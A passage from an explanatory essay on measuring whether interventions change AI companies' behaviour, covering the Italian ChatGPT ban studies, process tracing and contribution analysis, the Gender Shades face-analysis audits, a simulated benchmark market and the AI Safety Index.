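The outcomes are the money raised and the number of backers during the weeks of a campaign. They don't measure whether creators used less AI, whether backers understood the projects better or whether the finished products were good.

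### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. This gave economists a natural experiment, an outside event that splits people into groups somewhat as a lottery would. Programmers were convenient to study because GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, keeps a public log of their work on open projects.

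Two teams used difference-in-differences on these logs and got three different results. Three weeks into the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian programmers' output had halved for two days. Their larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced that paper and found no overall effect. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of 6.4%.

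| Paper | Users | Italy compared with | Period | Output overall | Less experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Days around the start of the ban | Releases halved for two working days, only among users who listed an organisation | No significant fall in releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before, four after | No significant change | About 8% more likely to be active on a given day |
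| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 16 weeks | Down 6.4% during the ban | Down 15.2% |

The first result, a drop in releases (finished versions of software that programmers publish for others to install), was always fragile. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity in two groups of users, and only releases fell significantly, in only one group. If the eight tests were independent and the ban had no effect, at least one would still come out significant about a third of the time. Discover Magazine's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It* nevertheless reported the claim that productivity in the industry had come to depend on ChatGPT.

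In the 2024 paper, newer users did more work without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced users closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for improvements). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners faulty code that took them a long time to fix, but acknowledge that the tool may just have been a distraction. The ban began a week before Easter, so they left out Good Friday and ran the same analysis on the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban. They found no similar pattern.

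Bonabi and colleagues reasonably object that a few days is too short to see a tool's effects on software development, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But this doesn't explain the disagreement, because their own estimates show the largest fall, 7.9%, in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The disagreement more likely comes from other choices in the design of the studies. One team measured how much programmers did, and the other measured whether they did anything that day. They also used different comparison countries, and "less experienced" meant the newest quarter of accounts in one paper and roughly the newest half in the other. If such choices can reverse the result for beginners, neither result is reliable.

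The 2025 paper's design does not support another of its main claims, that access to ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing by 9.6%. Knowledge sharing, which covers code reviews, discussions and issue reports, didn't change significantly during the ban. The 9.6% figure comes from comparing the month after the ban with the two months before it, and Italians had access to ChatGPT in both periods. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that programmers had spare capacity once access returned, but the comparison cannot test that.

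All three papers also have the small-numbers problem, despite their thousands of users. They treat each programmer as separate evidence, but the ban hit only one country, and anything else that happened in Italy that month could have affected all its programmers. A permutation test across countries could not give a p-value below 1/3 for the 2025 paper or 1/4 for the 2024 one. In two of the weeks before the ban, the gap between Italy and its comparison countries was at least 6% higher than in the last week before the ban. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the gap could move by about as much as the estimated effect without any ban.

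It is also uncertain how many programmers lost access. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used a synthetic control, built from about three weeks of data from other EU countries, to estimate what Italians would have done without the ban. On the first working day, Italian searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, were 52 points above the estimate on Google's relative scale of search interest. Over the week, use of Tor bridges, a harder-to-block way of browsing anonymously, was about 9% above the estimate, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. The GitHub studies therefore estimate the effect of a ban that people could get around, which may be much smaller than the effect of losing ChatGPT.

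The teams also disagree about which other AI tools programmers could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues cite launch dates showing that neither had reached Europe. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by similar amounts in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it didn't, which suggests that few people switched to it.

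GitHub logs cover only public activity, so they miss private projects, and a count of code changes doesn't measure whether the code is secure or useful. Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023) reports that other researchers found that the ban reduced the stock-market value of Italian firms relative to others. Share prices reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what happened to the firms' work.

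The Italian authority wanted to change how OpenAI handled personal data, not any of these outcomes. It lifted the ban after OpenAI had responded to its concerns. The ban very likely contributed to that response, but difference-in-differences can't estimate how much, because there was no equivalent company outside the ban to compare OpenAI with.

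## What can be learned when there is no comparison group?

Sometimes an effort reaches every company at once, or the only company of interest has no equivalent. For example, no equivalent of OpenAI escaped Italy's ban on ChatGPT, and none can show whether OpenAI would have paused a training run in August 2026 without the security incident that came before it. In such cases, researchers have to study the case itself, using documents, dates and the memories of people who took part. Political scientists and evaluators of aid programmes often work this way, and some have developed explicit methods for it.

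### Process tracing

Suppose one maker of hiring software adopts an incident-reporting policy three months after the non-profit publishes its template. Process tracing is a way to investigate whether the template was the reason. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, or roughly, evidence that helps to tell one explanation from another. The researcher lists the template and rival explanations, such as a new state law or a competitor's lawsuit, and establishes what happened at each point. The researcher then looks for evidence that one explanation predicts and the others don't.

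Establishing what happened can take much of the effort. One of Collier's examples is a study by Nina Tannenwald, who argued that horror at the atomic bombings of 1945 became a taboo that later kept the US from using nuclear weapons. Before she could test whether the taboo restrained anyone, she had to use official documents, memoirs and biographies to establish whether people were horrified, how widespread the horror was and whether it amounted to a taboo.

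Collier sorts evidence into four tests, which might look like this for the template:

- Straw in the wind: someone from the company attended a conference where the non-profit presented its template. This supports the explanation only slightly.
- Hoop: the company wrote its policy after it could have seen the template. If it didn't, the template can't be the cause, but thousands of unrelated policies would also pass.
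- Smoking gun: an internal email proposes the policy and attaches the template. Finding the email is strong evidence, while failing to find it means little, since most companies don't show outsiders their emails.
- Doubly decisive: a single piece of evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the rest. The evaluation website BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have evidence of this kind.

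Collier warns against treating these categories as rigid. In a 2019 addendum, he recommends newer work that treats the strength of evidence as a matter of degree and recognizes that rival explanations can both be partly true.

### How much is copied wording worth?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts numbers on these degrees. Say the researcher starts with a belief of 0.3 that the template caused the policy, then finds sentences in the policy copied from the template. If the template was the cause, the probability of copied wording is 0.6, because some companies would have rewritten it. If the template was not the cause, the probability is 0.05. The updated belief is

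(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215, or about 0.84.

If the researcher finds no copied wording, the belief falls to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.785, or about 0.15.

All three inputs are judgements. The table shows the updated belief after finding copied wording, with the 0.6 held fixed.

| Starting belief | Copied wording has probability 0.01 if the template was not the cause | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
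|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The 0.6 matters less. With the other two numbers at their original values, changing it to 0.3 gives 0.72 and changing it to 0.9 gives 0.89.

Most of the disagreement will therefore be about the probability of finding copied wording when the template was not the cause, and 0.05 is probably too low. A company that had to write a policy anyway, because of a new law, might well copy a free template to save its lawyers time. If half of the companies that would have adopted a policy anyway used the template, and 60% of those left copied sentences in it, that probability is 0.3 and the updated belief is only 0.46. Copied wording is excellent evidence that the company used the template, but much weaker evidence that it would have had no policy otherwise.

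*Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) works through a similar case, in which an evaluator wants to know whether one organisation's report influenced another's strategy. Befani puts the probability of finding large amounts of matching text at 0.50 if the report influenced the strategy and 0.05 if it didn't. She also advises evaluators to replace a vague claim of influence with a specific one, for example that the second organisation used a particular report to write a particular section. The specific claim is testable, but it is about use rather than influence.

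Evaluators who don't trust a single number can use a range. If Befani puts the second probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and starts from even odds, her updated belief is between 0.77 and 0.91. A critic can then challenge a specific assumption, for instance by finding other strategies that contain the same phrases but were not influenced by the report.

Befani suggests 0.95 and 0.50 for broad similarity of content without copied sentences. A belief that starts at 0.3 would rise only to 0.45 if the policy resembled the template, and would fall to 0.04 if it didn't. A researcher who has already counted copied wording shouldn't also count broad similarity, because a policy with copied sentences is bound to resemble its source.

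Befani's main worry is confirmation bias. Evaluators tend to underestimate how likely the evidence would be without the cause they favour, perhaps because they forgot that another organisation had published similar advice, or never checked. She therefore distrusts low estimates of this probability more than high ones when evaluators favour the explanation. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2014) adds that praise from someone with a stake in a project is weak evidence, because that person would probably praise it whether or not it worked. The same applies when the non-profit's annual report quotes praise from a company that wants to stay on good terms with it.

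### Contribution analysis

Process tracing examines one causal claim closely. An organisation with a long theory of change has several such claims, and contribution analysis helps it decide which ones need the most attention. John Mayne, who had worked in Canada's Office of the Auditor General, designed the method for programmes that cannot run an experiment. He described six steps in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a short guide from an agricultural research initiative:

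1. State the causal question, how much confidence the decision requires and what else could have influenced the result.
2. Write out the theory of change, with the assumptions and risks behind each link.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists.
4. Assemble a "contribution story" and look for its weak links.
5. Collect new evidence about those links.
6. Revise the story, and return to step 4 if it is still weak.

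The evaluator can claim that the effort contributed to the results if the theory behind it was reasonable, the activities took place, the expected results followed, and the evaluator has accounted for how much any other significant influences contributed.

Of the two hundred companies that received the non-profit's template, sixty adopted it, twenty filed reports and five repaired their tools. The mailing list and the policies are easy to document, but the evidence for the later links is weaker. In step 5, an evaluator would therefore interview staff at some of the twenty companies that filed reports and some of the forty adopters that didn't. If the twenty had a large customer that demanded reports, the evaluator would need to rewrite the theory of change.

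Mayne distinguishes three levels of analysis by how far along the chain the evaluator has to check. At the first level, the evaluator of a vaccination programme may only need to show that people received the vaccine, because earlier research has established that it works. At the second, the evaluator also shows that the programme changed the behaviour of the people it dealt with directly, and relies on earlier research for the rest. The third requires evidence about the later results too. Unless good research has already shown that filing reports leads companies to repair their tools, the non-profit must also check what happens after companies file them.

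Even a thorough analysis doesn't show what percentage of an outcome a programme caused. Mayne thinks "to what extent has the programme caused the outcome?" may be impossible to answer when many things influence the outcome, and recommends asking instead whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference. He and Befani later proposed applying the process-tracing tests to each link in the theory of change to show how much confidence it deserves, though they still expect the result to be "rarely definitive proof".

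The main danger is that the predicted events can happen for other reasons. If sixty companies adopt the template shortly before a reporting law takes effect, every step the non-profit predicted may have happened, but the law may still explain most of it. The analysis then depends on how well the evaluator has investigated the law. Mayne's guide calls primary research on outside influences unrealistic and asks only for reasonable efforts to gather the available information and opinions. An evaluator who follows it will usually know far more about the template than about other possible causes, which is the imbalance that worries Befani.

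The guide also tells evaluators to ask whether stakeholders agree with the story. Mayne clarified in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019) that stakeholders' opinions are not central to a contribution claim. That seems right, since the people involved often don't know what else was going on, and many of them want the programme to have worked.

### Outcome harvesting

Campaigners and lobbyists often can't predict who will respond to them, or how. Outcome harvesting therefore starts from changes that have already happened and works backward. *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012) defines an outcome as a change in what a person or organisation does, including its policies and relationships, so greater awareness doesn't count unless someone also behaves differently.

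The evaluator and the client first agree on which questions to answer. The evaluator then reads reports and press releases, and drafts short descriptions of who changed what, when and where, and how the programme contributed. Programme staff correct the drafts and add outcomes the evaluator has missed. Independent people who know about the change then confirm or dispute the descriptions. Finally, the evaluator analyses the descriptions together and helps the client use the findings.

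Much of the work is making claims specific enough to check. A sample draft credits an organisation's 2008 report on money for women's rights with inspiring a new American fund. The evaluator asks in the margin who created the fund, when and where, and whether the organisation did anything more than publish the report.

The method can cover many organisations and outcomes. In 2011 three evaluators collected 653 outcomes from 61 organisations that had received money from a United Nations fund against violence towards women. The method also finds results that nobody planned. For example, if an insurer read the template and started to demand incident reports from software companies, an evaluator who checked only the original two hundred companies would miss that change.

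But a count like 653 doesn't measure the success rate, because the collection leaves out organisations that heard the message and did nothing. The programme's own staff supply much of the information and may also suggest the people who confirm it. Wilson-Grau and Britt recognise that people reporting on themselves tend to leave out negative outcomes. They advise warning staff that readers will take an entirely positive report as a sign that the claims aren't credible or that the organisation isn't taking enough risks.

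An independent witness can confirm that the insurer changed its contracts and had read the template, but usually can't say whether it would have changed them anyway. Wilson-Grau and Britt don't expect witnesses to establish this, since they list seeking attribution instead of contribution among the common mistakes. An organisation that works on AI policy could sensibly harvest outcomes broadly, then use process tracing on the few that would justify most of its budget.

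### If two causes were each enough

Better evidence doesn't always settle who deserves the credit. Suppose a researcher proves that the template and a new state law both reached the company, and that either alone would have led it to adopt the policy. This is called overdetermination. Removing either one would have changed nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though the company would have had no policy if both had been missing.

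Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published a formula in 1953 that divides the credit differently. It credits each cause with what it adds, averaged over every order in which the causes could be added. Here, whichever comes first, the template or the law, adds the whole policy and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

Now suppose that neither was enough alone, perhaps because the law made managers willing to act and the template made it practical. Removing either would remove the policy, so each has a counterfactual effect of one whole policy, and the two effects add up to twice what happened. The Shapley shares always add up to the actual result, but they are half each in both cases, so they don't show whether an effort was redundant or indispensable.

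A funder deciding whether to pay for a template needs to estimate what would happen without it. If the law is certain to pass and would be enough, the template adds nothing to adoption, and a half share of the credit is no reason to pay for it. If the law has a 70% chance of passing and the template is certain to work, the template raises the chance of adoption by 30 percentage points. Funders also need to consider what other funders will do, because two who each rely on the other may both withdraw and leave the company with no policy. Shapley shares are more useful for dividing credit afterwards, such as when ten organisations all claim the same policy in their annual reports.

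A contribution claim addresses a different question, whether the template played any part at all. Mayne's *Making causal claims* says that an effort made a difference if it was a necessary part of a set of causes that were together sufficient to produce the result. The template passes this test whether the law was a substitute for it or a complement to it. An organisation can therefore truthfully say that it "made a difference" to a policy that would have existed anyway.

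### What 76 experts expected to work

Another option is to ask experts. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 of them on 27 measures developers could take. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

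Experts agreed most about reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, with agreement between 70% and 91% depending on the risk. For measures taken before deployment, agreement was 70% to 86% for risk assessments and 62% to 87% for outside audits. Experts were more divided over third-party thresholds for halting development or deployment, at 51% to 78%.

These figures record how effective experts expect the measures to be, not their measured effects. They don't even estimate the size of those effects, since an expert who expects a small reduction in risk can agree as readily as one who expects a large one. The survey also assumed that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them. Those assumptions leave out most of the steps at which the incident-reporting template could fail, so an expert could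 rate incident reporting as highly effective and still expect the template to achieve nothing.

The researchers chose measures partly for their plausible connection to lower risk, so broad approval is not surprising. Only 7.9% of the respondents came from industry, where people are most likely to know why a measure fails in practice. Three of the six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. Small differences between measures mean little, because even with a random sample of 76 experts, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and this sample was not random.

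The survey is most useful for forming an initial belief about whether changed practice reduces harm, the last link in a theory of change and the one where direct evidence is hardest to get. At least 91% of the experts also considered each measure technically feasible, which suggests they think the main obstacles are not technical.

### A simulated AI industry

In a simulation, researchers can run the same history twice with one thing changed, which they can't do in the real world. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers, an organisation that tests their models, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models play the developers' strategy teams, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules govern the customers and the media. In a second version, fixed rules govern all the participants.

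Each simulated AI model has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark, or standard test, gives each area a weight, and customers have their own weights. Each run lasts 40 rounds, and participants make decisions monthly. Developers spend their budgets, receive scores and try to work out what the tests reward. Customers choose developers partly by score, but their satisfaction depends on the abilities they need. No participant can see the true abilities or the exact weights.

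Dave and colleagues used this market to study hidden test sets, whose questions the tester keeps private so that developers can't train on them. They measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark. When all the tests went from public to hidden, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened on those three in all ten pairs of runs with language models. In runs with fixed rules instead, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks.

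This happens because the simulated hidden questions test a slightly different mix of abilities. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.5 on knowledge. If the public clinical test weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35, the model scores 0.605. If the hidden version weights them equally, it scores 0.65, although it is no more useful to a doctor. In the simulation, developers are stronger at reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole give it more weight than knowledge. When Dave and colleagues hid the questions but kept the same weights, the consistent pattern disappeared.

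The researchers chose those weights themselves, so repeating the simulation can't show that real hidden tests shift them this way. The result also depends on other choices. When the opening set of benchmarks included a test of specialist expertise, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules. When the researchers counted only customers who care most about safety, the gap switched between shrinking and widening on four of the 13 benchmarks.

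We can also learn less from the simulation about how developers respond to hidden tests than its design might suggest. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from applying different weights to the same abilities, and very little from developers changing what they worked on. Their earlier investments still mattered, because repeating the calculation with their starting abilities gives the wrong direction for three benchmarks.

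Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. They write that it "predicts no real market" and is meant to show which routes an effect might take, not how large the effect would be. They also outline how it could test disclosure laws and audits of voluntary commitments, but have not yet run those studies. Someone with access to both the public and hidden questions of a real benchmark could check their hypothesis about hidden tests by measuring whether the two sets reward different mixes of abilities.

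## Do public audits and rankings change the companies they name?

An auditor who names companies hopes that journalists will report the findings and that customers, staff or investors will complain. Managers may then decide that the complaints will cost more than a fix, and have engineers change the product. Any of these steps can fail. For example, customers may have no other supplier, or managers may put out a press release and leave the product unchanged.

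Auditors rarely go back to check what effect an audit had on the companies it named. The best-known exception is an audit of face-analysis software, which researchers repeated on the same products about a year later.

### Gender Shades and the repeat audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) sold them to businesses to add face analysis to their own software. About 80% of the faces in one standard test set and 86% in another were light-skinned, so good results on them were weak evidence that a product worked on darker-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point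 scale of skin types, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the last three darker.

The researchers ran the test in April and May 2017. All three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Differences in image quality could have explained this, because the European portraits were generally sharper, so the researchers also looked at the South African portraits alone, where quality was consistent. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24% and 36%.

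On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the paper, with company names removed, to the three companies. The New York Times reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

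| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4% | No test | 0.0% | No test | 8.7% |
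| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5% | No test | 0.0% | No test | 6.6% |

The test set had about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product misclassified roughly 56 of them in 2017 and four in 2018.

The companies reported better results than the repeat audit did. Microsoft announced that it had cut error rates for darker-skinned people by up to 20 times, while the audit found a fourteenfold cut for darker-skinned women. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own imitation of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. A customer who used every answer would have seen an error rate much closer to 17%.

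### Did the audit cause the repairs?

Nobody tested Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017, so their progress can't be compared with that of the named companies to see whether the audit made a difference. Amazon's product misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women in 2018. Its error rate could have been the same in 2017, or it could have been 50%, in which case the product improved by 19 points, as much as Microsoft's did, without any publicity from the audit. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about how fast the unnamed products improved, but they still conclude that the audit motivated the named companies to act.

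The gap between the two groups in 2018 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The three named companies had the three lowest error rates for darker-skinned women, but there are only ten ways to choose three companies from five, so the lowest p-value a permutation test could give is 0.1. The researchers also didn't choose the comparison companies at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. This means Kairos had already felt some of the pressure that the comparison companies were supposed to be free from.

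IBM's timeline also makes it harder to credit the audit for the company's new model. In the MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, from February 2018, the chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system said the company had been working on the model for eight to nine months. That means work began in about May or June 2017, half a year before the researchers sent IBM their paper. He said the model "isn't specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper, but that IBM had addressed her questions directly and tried her test. Quartz reported at the time that Microsoft told the researchers it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy.

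Companies have an interest in saying that they were going to fix a fault anyway, so neither statement is conclusive. But IBM released its new version two weeks after the first newspaper story, and no company builds and trains a new face-analysis model in two weeks, so public outrage can't have started the project. At most, the private notice in December and the prospect of publicity led IBM to finish sooner, or to check its model on darker-skinned women before release.

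The case that the audit prompted the updates is stronger for Microsoft and Megvii, whose updates came more than four months after the press coverage. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned Gender Shades when announcing their new versions. Megvii never replied to the researchers, and Fortune (2018) reported that it had not said publicly whether it would improve its software. It then made the largest improvement of the three for darker-skinned women, so a company's public response is a poor guide to what its engineers are doing.

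Raji and Buolamwini think it helped to name several competitors at once, because none of them would want to be the last to respond. Microsoft and Megvii released their updates one day apart, which fits this idea, though the timing could easily be a coincidence.

The pattern of the gains adds little evidence that the audit caused them. Darker-skinned women gained most and lighter-skinned men hardly at all, but any general improvement in the software would have produced much the same pattern. Darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors in 2017, and there were almost no errors on lighter-skinned men to remove.

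### Repairs to the audited task

A third test gives better evidence that audits influence companies, but also suggests a limit to that influence. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai. They tested five tasks on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, divided equally between darker- and lighter-skinned men and women. Earlier audits had covered only one of these tasks, gender classification. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the groups on which each product did best and worst.

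| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age, to within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Amazon's result on gender is the most informative. In August 2018 its error rate was 31 points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini named the company in January 2019, and nine months later the gap was half a point, or two photographs out of 400. The later test used different faces, and its pictures of celebrities may be easier, so the drop doesn't measure the audit's effect. But Clarifai had a gap of 19 points on the same celebrities, so the photographs can't have been easy for every product. Amazon was also under pressure from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU),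 which had published its own test of Amazon's software in 2018, and the later results don't separate the effects of the two audits.

The celebrity test also weakens the suspicion that the first repairs worked only on the faces in the original audit. The researchers hadn't shared their set of parliamentarians, but the paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild it and tune its product to those faces. If Microsoft had done only that, its product should have done worse on celebrities, but it got 99.94% of them right.

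On age, both audited companies had gaps of about 29 points, with darker-skinned women again worst off. Raji and colleagues cautiously suggest that public audits may only give companies a reason to fix the tasks the audits cover. This would be evidence that audits influence companies, since a company that fixes exactly what the auditor measured was presumably paying attention, but also that their influence is limited.

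The evidence that companies fixed only what the audits measured is weaker than it looks from the two large numbers. Guessing someone's age is harder than choosing between two genders, and nobody had measured the age gaps before the audits, so they may always have been about 29 points. Clarifai's gap was larger on gender than on age, the reverse of the audited companies, as we would expect if the audits had pushed Microsoft and Amazon to work on gender in particular. But this is only a partial check, since Clarifai's age gap was small partly because its product was bad at guessing anyone's age, with 55% correct overall. The other three tasks show no clear pattern. Amazon's gap on finding faces was under one point, although no earlier audit had covered that task.

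An audit of the hiring tool could have the same problem. If it measures only how the tool ranks graduates of women's colleges, the software company may fix that ranking and never check how the tool treats applicants who took time off to raise children.

### When the response is to withdraw the product

Making a product more accurate does not always make it less harmful. Raji and colleagues argue that sorting people into men and women, the task that was audited, excludes non-binary people even when the software works as intended, and that auditing for equal accuracy can make such a task look acceptable. Police forces might also use face recognition more if it made fewer mistakes.

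In June 2020, during protests in the United States over racial justice, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress passed a law. Raji and Buolamwini, who updated their study in 2022, note that shareholders had cited Gender Shades in a letter urging Amazon to stop selling to the police, and that Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to federal agencies. The audit gave campaigners numbers to quote, which is a fair basis for claiming that it contributed to the companies' decisions. But the protests explain much better why all three acted in the same month, more than two years after the audit.

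Twitter withdrew part of a product with less prompting. It had used an AI tool to choose which part of a photograph to show in a preview, and outside researchers found that the tool favoured white faces. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), Twitter's own team confirmed the bias, and the company stopped using the tool for most previews. The decision was probably easy because Twitter could show the whole picture instead, while IBM was selling its face analysis and had no such easy alternative.

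### Grades for whole companies

A ranking of companies covers much more than an audit of one product, so changes in it are harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling very powerful AI. The institute collected public documents and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven reviewers, most of them academics, used this evidence to grade each company from A to F in each area. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the reviewers agreed, though they can for the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

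In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment, and Google DeepMind was also in the top three. Meta came fourth, followed by two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades. No company did better than C− on existential safety, and most got a D or lower.

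The first edition, in late 2024, covered six companies, and only Meta got an F. By the winter 2025 edition, Meta was sixth and xAI fourth, both with a D. Meta has since risen to fourth and xAI has dropped to seventh.

Ranks exaggerate this movement. Meta gained two places, but it would have gained one without improving, because xAI fell below it. The average is also sensitive to individual reviewers. If one of the seven raises a company's grade from D to B in every area, the company's average rises by 2/7, or about 0.29 on a four-point scale, roughly the difference between a C and a C+. A change in the panel could therefore move a company up or down even if the company had done nothing.

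The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults) that cover catastrophic risks. If Meta's practices did improve, the main explanation other than the institute's index is the law. The institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and a company would write a fuller framework for a regulator whether or not anyone was grading it. xAI also updated its framework but fell in the index. Neither the law nor the index explains this difference between the two companies, because both faced the same deadlines and both were graded.

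Better evidence would come from the institute's advice to each company on how to raise its grade. An evaluator could list what the winter 2025 edition told Meta to do, and check whether Meta did more of those things than of similar things the edition left out. An internal message proposing a change because of the grade would be strong evidence that the index had an effect. The institute could also choose by lottery which half of its possible recommendations to each company to publish. With ten possible recommendations for each of nine companies, there would be 45 published and 45 unpublished ones to compare. Randomizing recommendations instead of companies would largely avoid the problem of having so few companies. A company might still guess and follow the unpublished advice, which would make the index look less effective than it was.

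xAI might also have fallen further without the index. Interviews with current and former staff would help to show where the chain broke. If managers never saw the grade, the failure was one of publicity. If they saw it and decided that no customer or investor would care, then more publicity of the same kind probably wouldn't help.

The index did not stop the leading companies from lowering their standards together. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, and the first three kept the top three places. A company that cares mainly about outranking its rivals loses nothing when they all lower their standards at once. The grades are supposed to follow an absolute standard, which should counteract this, but it is easier to write a headline about Anthropic coming first than about a slightly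 lower average.

### What restaurant grades suggest

Researchers have studied rankings for longer outside AI, and one of the most famous cases shows why the evidence needs careful reading. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene, which they had to display in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. By comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, they also estimated that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. For years this was a standard example of successful disclosure.

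In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the illness figures with more data and could not confirm the effect. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. If a county normally has 100 admissions a year and an outbreak raises this to 125, the return to 100 is a 20% fall, with or without posted grades. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties, none of which had changed how they graded restaurants.

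A similar mistake is easy to make with AI companies. Auditors and journalists tend to choose a company after something has gone wrong, and a company that has just had an unusually bad year will often do better the next year anyway. A researcher who starts measuring in the bad year will credit the audit with the recovery. Measurements from several earlier years would help show whether the company was simply returning to normal.

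The restaurant grades also had advantages that AI rankings lack. The law required them, customers saw them at the door while deciding where to eat, and hospitals kept independent records of the harm that the grades were meant to reduce. The AI Safety Index has no legal force, and few people who use a chatbot at work chose the supplier. Most of the risks it covers also have no equivalent of the hospital records, so even if a company rose from an F to an A, researchers could not tell how much safer anyone had become.

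## Do voluntary safety commitments change what companies do?

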